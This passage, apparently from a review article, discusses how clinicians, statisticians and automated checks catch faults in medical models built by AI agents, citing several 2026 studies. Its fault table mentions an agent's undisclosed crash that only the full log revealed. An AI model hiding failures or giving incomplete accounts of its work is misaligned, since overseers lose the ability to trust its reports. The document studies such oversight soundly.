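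In one of the 12 tasks, detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, a clinician warned that the model might use chest drains as a shortcut. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent suggested training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician agreed. The agent then used the detector's labels to make the main model depend less on drains.

The partial correlation used to measure this dependence fell from 0.53 to 0.07. Images with drains accounted for 40% of false alarms before the change and 19% afterwards, close to the 16% expected if drains made no difference. The model also got better at finding collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, the ones who still need a diagnosis. The AUROC for these patients rose from 0.70 to 0.90 on X-rays from Nagoya, Japan, and improved in every other patient group tested.

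This is strong evidence that a single remark from a clinician can remove a serious shortcut. However, nobody checked the drain labels in the main datasets by hand. The same detector supplied the labels used to reduce and to measure the dependence on drains, so any drains it missed could affect both steps.

The agent sometimes corrected the clinicians. When one asked for a model to outline the heart's chambers on an X-ray, the agent explained that the boundaries between chambers are hard to see on X-rays and recommended outlining the whole heart. But the agent also needed correcting. In its user guide for the collapsed-lung model, it recommended a threshold that favours specificity and finds only about 60% of cases, but it also wrote that a missed case is more harmful than a false alarm, which is a reason to favour sensitivity instead.

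Six clinicians tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All six found the communication efficient and felt the agent understood their goals, but three said the models would need extensive external testing before clinical use. The researchers didn't compare the system with an ordinary development team.

*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team guided an agent through the healthcare part of AgentDS, a data science competition. The three tasks were to predict readmission, emergency department costs and readiness for discharge, and the team came fifth overall. The team credits its decisions with raising F1 by 0.065 over the agent alone, mostly by telling the agent what information to extract from notes, bills and vital signs. For example, the agent proposed training a neural network on ten days of raw vital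 signs from only 1,000 hospital stays, but the team had it use simple summaries such as averages and trends instead.

This took 10 to 15 hours of human work per task. The estimated gain is rough because the team measured it by undoing its own decisions, and because the paper gives two different cross-validation scores for the final discharge model, 0.732 and 0.785. The data was also synthetic, so there was no real ward to compare it with.

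Two teams of experts treated similar predictors in opposite ways. The most important predictor in the discharge model was the average length of the notes, and Pulavarthy and colleagues took the importance of such features as support for their approach. The HACHI team had removed a predictor because it reflected how staff write. Note length might be a legitimate sign of how worried the nurses are, as in the CONCERN warning system, but it could also stop working when the hospital introduces a new note template.

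### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer given only a final report and an AUROC could have found very few of these faults. The table lists what would have revealed each fault and who would be best placed to notice it.

| Fault | What reveals it | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed known from an earlier scan | list of predictors, individual notes, where each patient came from | emergency doctor, with a data analyst to trace the cause |
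| Mention of a coma score | exact wording of the predictors | somebody who writes these notes |
| Missing surgical factors | list of predictors, instructions to the agent | anaesthetist |
| Gap between campuses | results by site | statistician |
| 184 missing eyes | code, number of patients left after each step | statistician or programmer |
| Injection count in the formula | plan and code side by side | statistician |
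| Undisclosed crash | full log | programmer |
| Better vision linked to a worse outcome | direction of each effect | eye doctor |
| Reliance on chest drains | individual X-rays, results with and without drains | radiologist |

No single reviewer knows enough to check everything in the table. An emergency doctor is unlikely to spot a strict inequality in a long script, and a statistician may not know that children often arrive with a scan from another hospital. A sensible minimum for the invented hospital is a doctor or nurse from the admitting ward, a statistician who can read code, and someone who knows how the database stores records.

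Reviewers should also look at individual patients. HACHI's review page gives priority to patients for whom the AI was wrong, which is a good way to find missing predictors but can miss leakage, because leakage makes predictions correct. The children with a known brain bleed were easy cases for the model, so a reviewer who read only the errors would probably not have seen them. In the invented hospital, reviewers could read the records of all 40 patients in the validation set who died, including those whose deaths the model predicted confidently. At ten minutes a record, this would take less than seven hours and leave the test set untouched.

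### How strong is the case for review?

None of these studies randomly assigned models to be reviewed by experts or not. HACHI compares each model with the one from the round before, so some of the improvement might have come from simply running the agent again. In the preprint, letting the agent search for longer within a round didn't significantly raise the validation AUROC, which is some evidence against this explanation.

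The teams were also small and mostly judged their own work. Members of both HACHI teams co-wrote the preprint, which acknowledges that a different team might not have achieved similar results. The Moorfields researchers had a published analysis to compare with, which a hospital building a new model won't have. Their study shows what errors an agent makes, but not how many of them a reviewer without such an analysis would find.

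People often miss errors that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made deliberate mistakes. Participants readily noticed a fault when it made a test fail, but when the tests passed they often missed it while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews, one person described the effect of a run of good results: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." These tasks were not clinical, but a medical model built by an agent also usually comes with working code and a good score.

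This is also a problem for the legal duty of human oversight, which a hospital could formally meet by appointing someone who approves everything.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged 40 analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers for each. Their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI reviewer matched the majority's verdict on 28 of the 40. Opposing personas led the agents to opposite conclusions from the same data, but the reviews found no major errors in most of the analyses. A model can therefore pass review and still depend heavily on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently.

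A better way to test expert review would be to plant known faults in agent-built models, assign the models at random to different kinds of reviewer, and count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Until someone does this, the case for expert review rests on a few striking examples. These show convincingly that experts can find serious faults, but not how often a typical hospital team would.

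### What software can check instead

Human reviewers can tire or become too trusting after a run of good results, and automated review avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues built it into AMID, their team of agents for medical imaging. The agents that write the models can't approve their own work. A separate process reviews a frozen copy of the code outside the session where the agent wrote it. It checks that the agent used the permitted data and the right split, computed the metric correctly and produced a complete set of predictions. It also checks that every result can be traced to the code that produced it. A model that fails can't influence the search, however high its score, but the agents may repair and resubmit it.

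Liu and colleagues' checks would catch many of the errors that agents made in earlier studies, such as a faulty scoring function. They also leave a record that a human reviewer can inspect. But Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested how much the checks contribute, and they acknowledge that good competition scores don't establish clinical safety. The checks also test whether a result is valid, not whether it is useful, so a model that predicted the same artery layout for every scan passed them.

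AI reviewers can find errors that human reviewers miss, because they read code that people tend to skip. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), they found programs that ran without errors but computed the wrong quantity, and others that silently dropped observations. Human reviewers of the same analyses had not raised these problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist, who thought the human reviewers were very good, wrote that "AI only exceeded them in checking the code". An AI reviewer might well have found the missing eyes at Moorfields, which are this kind of error.

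AI reviewers seem much weaker at noticing what is missing or shouldn't be there. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. About 25% of human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of AI comments, while the AI reviewers commented far more on formatting. Given the same changes that people had reviewed, three AI reviewers together raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Instruction files are very different from clinical models, so the exact figures don't carry over, but the surgical factors missing from the kidney model were this kind of omission.

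For the invented hospital, it makes sense to automate every check that can be written as a rule and save the experts' time for the rest. A provenance verifier can exclude late columns, and naming calibration in the objective prevents most calibration errors. Other programs can compare results by site, count the patients left after each step and check the formula against the plan. An AI reviewer can then read all the code. If the statistician doesn't have to do these checks by hand, eight hours of expert time is enough for a serious discussion of the predictors and several dozen patient records.

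### Faults that only someone who knows the ward would recognise

The mentions of a brain bleed got past an automated check. The HACHI team had already filtered most of the notes by time stamp, and a provenance verifier that relied on the same time stamps would have accepted them too. Catching the problem required someone who knew that a note of a brain bleed usually means a scan has already taken place. Similarly, software can measure how much a model depends on chest drains, but only after someone thinks to test for them. An LLM might suggest a well-known shortcut like this one, but it can't account for how the nurses on a particular ward write their notes unless somebody tells it.

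Suppose some patients are admitted to the invented hospital for end-of-life comfort care, and this is recorded as their reason for admission. They account for 5 of the 40 deaths in the validation set. The reason is known at admission, so using it isn't leakage. It predicts death very well, the predicted risks are correct, and the same is true at other hospitals and in later years. Net benefit counts each of these patients as a correct flag.

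But nobody would move a dying patient who has chosen comfort care to a bed with alarms and continuous monitoring. The model would have passed every automated check described so far, even though some of its best results came from patients it can't help. A nurse reading the records of the highest-risk patients would probably notice the problem within minutes, and the hospital could then exclude patients receiving comfort care from the cohort.
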